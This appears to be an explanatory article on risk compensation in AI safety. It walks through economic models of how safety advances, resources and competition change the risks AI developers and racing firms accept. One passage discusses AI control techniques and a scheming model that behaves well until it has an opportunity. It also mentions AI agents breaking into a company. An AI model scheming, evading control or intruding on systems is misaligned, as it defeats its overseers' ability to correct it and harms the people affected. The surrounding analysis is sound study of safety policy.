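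The gain in attainable safety grows with performance on average, but it doesn't have to keep growing. In Trammell's model, raising S from 2 to 3 increases attainable safety by 0.11 at p = 1, 0.15 at p = 2, 0.13 at p = 4 and 0.05 at p = 8. At S = 2, a developer with k = 1 chooses p = 1, where the gain is still growing, and its safety falls when S rises, while one with k = −1 chooses p = 3, where the gain is already shrinking, and its safety rises. The argument proves that safety work reduces how much safety a developer must give up for extra performance somewhere on the frontier, but a prediction about a particular developer depends on whether it is choosing there. Trammell accepts that, near the performance ceiling, safety work probably reduces how much performance a developer must give up for extra safety.

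Modeling Cooperation calls it "highly unlikely" in practice that an advance would raise total risk. In its model, this happens only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides which competitor wins. With a single developer, there is no contest to win, so the formula doesn't matter. Nor does the advance have to work at every level. In the example of the modest and ambitious systems, it worked on only one of them, and chosen safety fell because that was the one the developer had been holding back. Modeling Cooperation's doubts are therefore less reassuring about a developer with no close rivals. (Competition changes the response in other ways too.)

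### Are developers holding anything back?

A developer can compensate for a safety advance only if fear of a catastrophe was limiting what it deployed. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* saw no such "meaningful restraint" at the time and thought there might never be any. If developers already go as fast as they can whatever the danger, they cannot speed up in response to safety work, so it makes their systems safer.

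Trammell agreed that developers showed little restraint in 2024 but thought there was a good chance this would change. A future system might offer utopia if it worked but carry a large risk of catastrophe. Its developer would have far more to gain from taking risks than it does with an ordinary chatbot, but it would also have a strong reason to wait, and so would stay well below the ceiling. In that case, safety research could help for years and then start to backfire just as the danger became serious.

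The same reader argued that much technical safety work would help even then, because people learn from it how large the risks are. If several developers are holding back, the one that most underestimates the danger may be the first to press ahead. Research that brings their estimates closer together makes this less likely. Trammell welcomed the point and concluded that worry about risk compensation could be a reason to keep safety work focused on revealing risks. For example, a developer may learn from dangerous-capability tests that a system is riskier than it thought, but the tests don't make the system any safer to deploy.

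### Techniques that stop working on stronger systems

Some safety techniques work only on fairly weak systems, which limits how far a developer can compensate by raising performance. Suppose S = 2 and k = 1, so the developer chooses p = 1 and s = 0.61. A new technique then raises S to 5, but only for systems with p up to 1.5. The developer stops at p = 1.5, where s = 0.74. If the technique had worked on every system, the developer would have chosen p = 4, and s would have fallen to 0.45.

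| Technique works up to | Performance chosen | Safety chosen |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| p = 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| p = 4 or above | 4 | 0.45 |

A technique that works up to p = 2.5 leaves chosen safety unchanged. So a method that disappoints its inventors by failing on the most capable systems can lead developers to choose a safer system than a method that works on everything would. This advantage ends if later research extends the method to stronger systems.

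It also disappears if the developer doesn't know about the limit. Suppose the technique works only up to p = 1.5, but the developer believes it works on everything. The developer deploys a system with p = 4 and expects s to be 0.45. But S is still 2 for that system, so s is only 0.14.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, worry about this kind of false security in society as a whole. Techniques that make current systems very safe may persuade people that AI is safe in general, and discourage rules for later systems on which the techniques will fail. For example, they think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behave better. They add that Microsoft's not doing so may have been good for the world, because the chatbot's bad behavior alerted many people to the problem without doing much harm. They recommend that researchers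 state whether they expect a technique to keep working on more capable systems.

### What if developers misjudge the risk?

Many people who work on AI safety think the big companies underestimate the risks they are creating. In Trammell's model, such an error can make systems much more dangerous without changing how developers respond to safety work. Suppose a developer always believes that twice as much safety work exists as actually does. It then chooses p = 2S − k. With k = 0, its safety is 0.14 instead of 0.37, but still doesn't depend on S.

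Errors about how much *additional* safety work helps are different. Suppose k = 0 and the developer believes safety is e^(−p/Sᶻ). The developer is right if z = 1, overestimates the benefit of additional work if z > 1, and underestimates it if z < 1. Given this belief, it chooses p = Sᶻ.

| Safety work S | Actual safety if z = 0.5 | Actual safety if z = 1 | Actual safety if z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
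| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

A developer that underestimates safety progress becomes safer as research advances, because it takes on less added risk than the research allows. Trammell therefore suggests favoring safety work that seems less effective than it is. The extreme case would be making systems safer in secret, but he doubts this is often possible, because a developer usually has to know about a technique to use it. One reader proposed a more practical rule, which is that if people greatly overestimate how much a project has reduced risk, it is worth spending time correcting them.

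### How quickly do developers respond?

A developer can't always deploy a more capable system as soon as it becomes safer to do so. With k = 1, an advance that raises S from 2 to 5 first raises the safety of the developer's existing choice, p = 1, from 0.61 to 0.82. Safety falls to 0.45 only when the developer moves to p = 4. Trammell recommends working in areas where this delay is long. He thinks safety measures usually seem to do some good when people study them both because of such delays and because developers and users are often near the ceiling. He expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, but thinks it should be more than complete if k is positive and performance is far below the ceiling.

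Delays also make compensation hard to detect. A researcher who publishes a safety paper and sees no faster deployment a month later has learned very little about its long-run effect. For the same reason, a study that follows a safety measure for a short time may record the initial gain and miss the later loss. (Studies of drivers face this difficulty as well.)

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post written after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, describes another kind of delayed response. Incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of danger, so they put more effort into safety. This leads to fewer incidents, and awareness and effort fall again. Safety work by outsiders that prevents incidents may therefore only replace effort that those incidents would have prompted. Unlike in Trammell's model, this could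 happen even if developers were at the performance ceiling, because it works through changes in their safety effort.

The post also suggests that companies shouldn't yet adopt AI control techniques, so that their models' failures become visible while the models are still too weak to take over the world. This would be a dangerous gamble, because someone would have to judge correctly when models stop being too weak, and the incidents would help only if they led to better safety. The post itself says that the adjustment can be slow and jerky, and that a lack of incidents doesn't prove safety, because a scheming model may behave well until it has an opportunity. The post's argument is more persuasive as a reason to support work that companies wouldn't otherwise do.

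### When lower safety is a loss

A developer can be better off after an advance even if it then chooses a riskier system. It could have kept its old system, which is now at least as safe as before, so if it judges the risks correctly, it switches only because it expects to gain. In the example with two systems, its expected value rises from 0.90 to 0.975 even though s falls from 0.90 to 0.75. If a catastrophe would harm nobody else, there is no reason to regret the advance.

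A catastrophe would also harm people outside the company. Suppose the public benefits from performance as much as the developer does but has more to lose, so the public's fallback value is 5 and the developer's is 1. The ceiling is again 4. The table gives the expected payoffs, s × (p + k), when the developer chooses the system.

| Safety work S | Safety chosen | Developer's payoff | Public's payoff |
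|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.54 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.35 | 6.03 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 4.52 | 8.14 |

The developer gains from every advance, but the public loses at first and isn't better off than at S = 1 until S passes about 6.8. Guest and colleagues call this range the "dangerous valley", where systems are safe enough for the developer to want to deploy them but not safe enough to benefit society. The public's payoff starts to recover before chosen safety does. Between S = 3 and S = 5, safety falls from 0.51 to 0.45, but the public's payoff rises because the public gains more from the extra performance than it loses from the reduced safety. Chosen safety alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an advance has helped or harmed the public.

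A developer may also enter the valley because it misjudges the risk. Guest and colleagues add that very capable models might be dangerous before release. If so, the same problem arises when a company decides whether to start or continue training one. The researchers are still confident that governments and companies can manage these problems well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall.

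One proposed remedy is a "Windfall Clause", under which AI developers would give away part of any extremely large profits. In the model, a developer that keeps only half of the value of performance maximizes s × (p/2 + 1), which leads to the same choice as doubling k from 1 to 2. At S = 2 it then deploys nothing, and the public's payoff is 5 instead of 3.64. At S = 5 it chooses p = 3 and s = 0.55, which raises the public's payoff from 4.04 to 4.39, before counting any money the public receives. A real clause would apply only above a very high profit threshold, so it wouldn't restrain a developer that didn't expect to reach it.

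The public would be best off if S could jump from 1 to 40 without any deployments in between. But research usually advances in smaller steps, and a developer may deploy a new system after each one. If it deployed systems at S = 2, 3, 5, 10 and 40, and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all five deployments would be about 8%, compared with 90% if it waited until S = 40.

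## Do developers with more resources choose more safety?

An AI developer can get richer without any new safety technique, for example by raising money, buying more computing power or finding a better way to train models. Whether it then chooses more safety depends partly on whether a catastrophe would destroy its new wealth and partly on how much it values extra performance.

Suppose the firm that reviews its agents' actions, whose frontier is p = 1 − s², also owns an advertising business worth 0.5. The firm keeps the business if it deploys nothing and loses it in a catastrophe, so the business acts like a fallback value. Owning it raises the firm's choice of s from about 0.58 to about 0.71.

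Money that would survive a catastrophe doesn't have this effect. If the firm has already paid out 0.5 to its shareholders, it maximizes s × p + 0.5 and still chooses s ≈ 0.58. A severe enough catastrophe, however, would make that money worthless too. A developer that maximizes w × s + p responds to neither kind of wealth, because it will give up the same amount of performance per unit of safety however rich it is.

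### When capability gains pay for safety

Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that capability research increases a developer's safety budget, which is how much usefulness it will give up for safety. The argument is about a developer that takes the risks seriously but can't go slowly, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. If each increase in this developer's rate of progress is worth less to it than the last, anything that makes it more powerful will lead it to give up more usefulness for safety.

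Spending more doesn't always make systems safer. Some safety measures, such as a set of tests that needs the same computing at any company, take a fixed amount of capability. Others take a share of it, such as reviewing a quarter of all actions, which delays a quarter of the agents' work and therefore delays more work when the agents are more productive.

Suppose a developer has capability Y before safety measures and c after them. If a safety level of s reduces capability by an amount that doesn't depend on Y, then c = Y − s². If it reduces capability by a share of Y, then c = Y(1 − s²). The developer maximizes s + v(c), where v(c) is the value it gets from capability. The table shows what it chooses at Y = 1, where the two cases are the same, and at Y = 2.

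| Value of capability v(c) | Safety at Y = 1 | Safety at Y = 2, fixed amount | Safety at Y = 2, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (no diminishing returns) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2√c | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| ln c | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| −1/c | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

If safety measures take a fixed amount of capability, any diminishing returns to capability are enough to make developers with more of it choose more safety. If the measures take a share of capability, returns must diminish faster than they do with a logarithm. With v = ln c, every doubling of capability adds the same value, so reviewing a quarter of the AI's actions loses the same value at any level of capability. With v = 2√c, a developer whose capability doubles gives up slightly more of it for safety, 0.22 instead of 0.20, but this is a smaller share, so safety falls from 0.45 to 0.33.

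Shlegeris adds that the effect is weaker than it seems, because capability advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of a competitor and finds a technique that saves it four months. If it keeps the technique secret, it can spend four extra months on safety without shortening its lead. If the competitor soon learns enough to save three months, the developer can spend only one extra month. Chips don't spread this way, so a developer that buys more chips may keep more of its advantage than one that finds a better technique.

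The argument also depends on the developer wanting safety for its own sake. In another of Shlegeris's cases, the developer cares much less about the risks, but its employees win concessions up to some total cost, for instance by threatening to quit. The safety budget then depends on the employees' bargaining power. A richer company may have more to lose if they leave, but it can also afford to replace them.

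### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Economists have asked a similar question about whole economies. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) summarizes models by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020, later developed with Trammell). In both, inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety technology. As a society gets richer, it shifts towards safety and accepts slower growth in return for a better chance of survival. It does this because people who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, and they must survive to enjoy what they have.

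In the models, a society maximizes s × u(c), where s is the probability of survival, c is consumption and u(c) is the value of that consumption. Each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the last. To raise s by 1%, the society will give up about u/(c × u′) percent of its consumption. The table gives this percentage for three versions of u.

| Consumption c | u = √c | u = ln c | u = 1 − 1/c |
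|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 1.4% | 3% |
| 8 | 2% | 2.1% | 7% |

Each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the last in all three columns, yet with u = √c the society gives up the same share at every level of wealth. The share grows only if a 1% rise in consumption raises u by a smaller percentage as the society gets richer. Clancy notes that how far a society shifts towards safety depends strongly on this curvature. Logarithmic utility is enough here, although it wasn't for the developer in the previous table, because a catastrophe now destroys all the value of consumption and a richer society therefore also has more to lose.

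Some data fit the theory. Jones found that health has taken a rising share of both research spending and total spending, and a later study that Clancy cites found that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Clancy describes this evidence as correlational. It is also weak evidence about AI developers, because people buy health care mainly for themselves and their families, while a safer AI system mostly protects people its developer doesn't know.

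A company may also lack the diminishing marginal utility of wealth that makes a rich society cautious. An investor with a small part of their savings in an AI developer values the developer's second billion dollars of profit almost as much as its first. If the developer acts for such investors, it has little reason to buy more safety as it grows. A richer public could still demand more safety through laws or through what it buys.

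In Aschenbrenner's model, a larger economy carries a greater risk of catastrophe each year, other things equal, but faster growth can still reduce the total risk because society becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner. For example, if a society faces a 1% risk each year for 50 years before it reaches that point, its total risk over the period is about 39%. If faster growth shortens the period to 25 years but raises the yearly risk to 1.5%, the total falls to about 31%. If the yearly risk rises to 2.5% instead, the total is about 47%, and slower growth would have been safer.

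### When cheaper computing makes systems less safe

Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when computing gets cheaper for competing developers. If a developer devotes an amount X_s of computing to safety and X_p to performance, this formula gives its odds of avoiding a disaster:

odds = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ), where p = B × X_p^β.

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing devoted to them. The remaining parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. It can be negative if safety and performance go together, as they might for self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe.

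If the developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers the probability of avoiding a disaster exactly when θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. The extra safety computing multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^α. The extra performance computing raises performance by a factor of 2^β, which multiplies the odds by 2^(−θβ). Together they multiply the odds by 2^(α − θβ), which is less than 1 when θ is greater than α/β.

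Suppose α = β = 0.5, so safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing, and the odds start at 4 to 1.

| θ | Effect of doubling both inputs on the odds | One developer's safety | Chance that neither of two developers causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | – | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 1 | × 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

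Safety falls at θ = 1.5 even though the frontier has moved outward. A developer that had split its computing equally could keep its performance the same and use all the additional computing for safety, which would triple X_s and multiply the odds by 1.73. But its competitor can also buy more computing, so the developer would probably fall behind. If it instead doubled its performance computing, it would need 2.8 times as much safety computing to keep the odds the same.

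Jensen and colleagues found this rule by solving the model numerically for many parameter values. The pattern is robust, but they don't claim to have proved it. The paper's introduction states the condition backwards, but its formulas support the version given here. They also acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing than on how performance does. In the model, the answer therefore depends on whether θ is above or below α/β, but the model doesn't establish which is true for AI.

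The results change if only one developer gets cheaper computing. A modest subsidy can reduce safety, because it gives both developers reason to compete harder. A very large subsidy brings the probability of avoiding a disaster close to 1, because the competitor can no longer keep up and the subsidized developer can use its cheap computing for safety. The large-subsidy result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If the developer valued more performance for its own sake, it might keep buying performance after its competitor had dropped out.

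Subsidizing the more cautious developer isn't reliably better either. Its competitor may cut more corners to catch up than the cautious developer would have if the competitor had received the subsidy. The case for subsidizing the cautious developer is strongest when its competitor thinks safety is nearly free and only the winner can cause a disaster.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising for improving safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a discount rewards safety directly, while a lower price lets developers spend everything they save on performance.

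### How the number of competitors matters

The effect of resources also depends on how many firms are competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety reduces the risk of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

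The three economists find a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI and above which each expects to lose but races anyway. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives reverses at the critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then invest in both speed and safety. It follows that extra resources raise the risk when there are many firms.

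A simplified race, using formulas invented for illustration rather than taken from the economists' paper, gives the same pattern. The winner's safety s equals the share of its resources it devoted to safety, and a firm's chance of reaching AGI in any short period is proportional to the resources it devotes to speed. A firm gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a catastrophe, and every firm gets −1 if there is a catastrophe. Firms discount future payoffs at 10% a year. The table's first column gives each firm's resources as the average time it would take to build AGI alone if it devoted nothing to safety.

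| Time to AGI alone at full speed | Safety with 2 firms | Safety with 3 firms | Safety with 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 5 years | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The critical number here is three. In the first row, a firm with one competitor has a 50% chance of winning, so it expects to gain about 0.38 from winning safely and lose 0.24 from a catastrophe, a net gain of 0.14. With ten firms, each expects to gain only 0.07 and lose 0.29, so each would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if somebody is going to build it, a firm expects 0.42 from winning and −0.29 from letting another firm win, so it races. Dziuda likewise explains that real firms might race at a loss because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

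Firms in this example care about speed both because they want to beat their competitors and because they care how soon AGI arrives. With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI and wants it soon. If both have ample resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so each gains less by hurrying and devotes more to safety. With ten firms, each expects to lose from AGI and has a reason to hold back, because delay postpones the loss. If all ten have ample resources, no single firm can delay AGI for long, so the reason to hold back weakens and each devotes more to speed. With three firms, the expected gain and loss cancel, and resources don't affect safety.

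In this race, doubling the resources for both speed and safety leaves the danger unchanged, as when θ equals α/β in Jensen and colleagues' model. The change in safety therefore comes entirely from the firms' incentives. In reality both mechanisms could be at work, so even two well-funded firms could choose less safety if more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. In the simplified race, a pool that would let a single firm build AGI in one year at full speed gives s = 0.86 if one firm has it all, 0.78 if two share it and 0.71 if ten do. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Merging ten firms into two raises s from 0.71 to 0.78, and then doubling their resources raises it to 0.79,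 so nearly all the benefit comes from the mergers.

Fragmentation has more mixed effects in other models. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that extra labs make each lab race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

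Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider policies that change incentives without giving firms more resources. A firm that convincingly commits to going slowly and investing in safety can lead its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. They suggest that some AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development partly because a rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

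Slowing research may also reduce risk more than devoting more computing to safety. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs each devote 5% of their computing to safety, and the probability of a catastrophe is 75%. Raising the safety share to 25% at every lab lowers that probability to 53.6%. A rule that slows research at all three labs lowers it to 4.1%, because they have more time to learn about safety before they build the most dangerous systems. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario. Gan also assumes that safety research has diminishing returns, so five times the computing makes the labs learn only about 1.6 times as fast.

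## How do rivals change the response to a safety advance?

A safety advance usually reaches several developers. If they compete, each has to consider how the others will use it. A developer that uses the whole advance to become safer may lose to one that uses it to raise performance.

### A small contest

In an invented example, n firms compete for a market, and each has the straight frontier p = 1 − s, where p is performance and s is the probability that its system is safe. A firm's chance of winning the market equals its share of the firms' total performance, and it keeps the prize only if its own system is safe. Its expected payoff is therefore s times its share.

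A small increase in safety raises the payoff by a proportion 1/s per unit added. It also lowers the firm's performance, which reduces its share by a proportion (1 − 1/n)/p if all the firms are alike. (The 1/n appears because the firm's own performance is part of the total.) When these two proportions are equal, no firm gains by changing its choice, which economists call an equilibrium. This happens at

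s = 1/(2 − 1/n).

The same steps work for curved frontiers.

| Frontier | One firm | Two firms | Five firms | Very many firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowed-out, p = 1 − s² | 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Straight, p = 1 − s | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Bowed-in, p = (1 − s)² | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

A firm with no rivals wins whatever its performance, so it gives up nearly all its performance for safety. With very many firms, one firm's performance hardly affects the total, and each firm chooses as if it were maximizing the product of its safety and performance, s × p. Rivalry lowers safety least on the bowed-out frontier. There, the last units of safety reduce performance the most, so firms under competitive pressure give up those units first and then have less reason to cut safety further.

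Now suppose all the firms on the straight frontier get one of the three advances considered earlier.

| Advance shared by all firms | New frontier | Safety with two firms | Safety with five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p = 1 − s | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Cheaper-safety shift | p = 1 − 0.8s | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Cheaper-performance shift | p = 1.25(1 − s) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Pure income gain | p = 1.2 − s | 0.80 | 0.67 |

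In this contest, the number of rivals affects the level of safety firms choose, but not how that level responds to an advance. The shift that makes performance easier to achieve multiplies every firm's performance by 1.25, so their shares don't change and neither does their safety. The shift that makes safety easier to achieve raises s by a quarter however many rivals there are, just as it did for a single developer that maximizes s × p.

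If only one of two firms gets the cheaper-safety shift, it raises its safety to 0.83 while its rival stays at 0.67. Each still wins half the time, so the firm could share the technique without reducing its chance of winning. If only one firm gets the cheaper-performance shift, it wins about 53% of the time, which gives it a reason to keep the advance secret. Its safety rises slightly to 0.68, while its rival's falls to 0.65.

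A catastrophe at one firm might also destroy the prize for every other firm. This wouldn't change the firms' choices here, because no firm can affect its rivals' safety, but it would make the total risk much larger. If every firm deploys its system and the risks are independent, the probability that two firms at s = 0.67 both avoid a catastrophe is 0.44. The cheaper-safety shift raises that to 0.69. For five firms, it raises the probability from 0.05 to only 0.16.

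### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also assumes a straight frontier. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses its safety s. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

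The model includes enmity, e, which measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who builds a successful AI. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s, so the team gains εes/μ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

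s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five choose 0.2. Extra rivals lower safety more than in the small contest because a slightly higher score adds just as much to a team's chance of winning when there are many teams as when there are few.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it completely safe. A safety advance can therefore be modelled as an increase in μ. If the advance means that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by 0.8 instead of 1, the score becomes c − 0.8s. This ranks the teams in the same order as 1.25c − s, so the advance has the same effect as raising μ by a quarter.

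The table shows the probability of avoiding a disaster before and after this advance, starting from μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.41 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.65 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.17 → 0.21 |

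Making safety easier to achieve helps whenever some risk remains. An advance that made performance easier to achieve would multiply all the scores by the same number, so the same team would win and nobody would choose differently.

In all three rows, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes large risks if the race is close. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks. Adding rivals can then sometimes lower the risk of disaster, because a weak team is less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0%.

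Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, which depends mainly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to direct research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little. They are more hopeful about enmity, which joint projects and shared discoveries might reduce. Bova and colleagues show that a Windfall Clause could also reduce enmity, because losing is less bad if the winner gives part of its profits to causes that the losers also value. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and each firm considers that donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625. For two teams that know nobody's capability, s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which is more than it rises under the shift that makes safety reduce performance less.

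### Advances that competition cancels out

In the safety-performance tradeoff model of Trager and colleagues (2022), competing firms can fully offset a safety advance by taking more risk, until they reach the performance ceiling.

The small contest behaves the same way if we replace its frontier with Trammell's formula, s = e^(−p/S). Each firm then chooses p = S(1 − 1/n), up to a ceiling of 4 in this table.

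| Safety work S | Performance, two firms | Safety, two firms | Performance, five firms | Safety, five firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.61 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.61 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.78 |

Two firms use all the safety work between S = 2 and S = 8 to increase performance. Five firms choose less safety at first but reach the performance ceiling sooner, at S = 5, after which further safety work makes their systems safer. Between S = 5 and S = 8, the same research therefore improves safety only in the more competitive industry.

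Safety research may lead to techniques that raise the ceiling, a possibility Modeling Cooperation's model ignores. Modeling Cooperation expects this to cause some risk compensation, though less than when firms are far below the ceiling. In the table, if the ceiling rose from 4 to 5 at S = 16, safety would fall from 0.78 to 0.73, which is still well above 0.61.

### Why enmity can make safety advances more reliable

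*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states that race to deploy a risky technology. Each state learns more about the technology over time. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing the race. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numbers are provisional.

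In a simplified model, greater enmity makes a state willing to accept a higher risk of disaster to avoid losing. Suppose the powerful version reduces the state's chance of losing by 20 percentage points but raises the probability of a disaster by d. If the harm to the state is 1 from a disaster and e from losing, where e rises with enmity, the state prefers the powerful version when 0.2e is greater than d.

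| Added risk d of the powerful version | Risk the state adds if e = 0.3 | Risk the state adds if e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points | 0 | 10 points |
| 8 points | 0 | 8 points |
| 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |

The bitter rival (e = 0.6) starts using the powerful version once d falls below 12 points, and every later advance reduces the risk it creates. The milder rival (e = 0.3) holds back until d falls below 6 points. An advance from 8 points to 5 therefore lowers the risk from the bitter rival, which already uses the powerful version, but raises the risk from the milder one, which switches to it. The bitter rival is never safer than the milder one, but because it switches earlier, there is less safety left to lose from later advances.

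Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. Beyond some level of safety, further advances always reduce the total risk, and that level is lower when enmity is high. In one of their examples, with e = 0.3 and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Slightly above 17%, the state that is behind waits in one equilibrium. Making the powerful version a little safer can therefore remove that restraint and raise the total risk. In the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, they warn that safety steps "will be attenuated or reversed by risk compensation" if competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

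The state that is behind may be the more dangerous one. If enmity is high and it still has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology, it will gamble on deploying something it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so total risk falls. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to win even by gambling, it waits, and catching up makes the race riskier. Sharing safety knowledge with a rival can therefore lower or raise the total risk, depending on how hostile the two sides are and how far apart.

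### Pacing and racing

Real developers can also change speed when they see what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If both firms pace, staying level with the threshold, they run no risk.

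A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the danger above the threshold is a constant rate λ per unit of time. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the danger λ. If a firm's rival is going to race anyway, slowing down to the threshold lowers the growth of the firm's own profits by (1 − g)α. These two amounts divide the possible outcomes:

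- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. If each expects the other to race, both race.

Safety research can affect either g or λ, with opposite results. Take α = 2 and β = 1.

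| Speed of safety g | Danger λ | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Pacing only |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Pacing only |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Racing only |

In the first three rows, safety research speeds up, so firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. In the last three, research makes being above the threshold less dangerous, so firms lose their reason to hold back. At λ = 0.3, two racing firms have about a 78% chance of a disaster within five units of time, while firms that pace have no chance of one.

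Faster safety research doesn't always rule out racing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that grows in proportion to how far firms are above the threshold. If safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, racing firms pull ahead of it slowly, so the danger stays low for a long time. With α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium at every g if the danger rises by less than 4 for each unit of distance.

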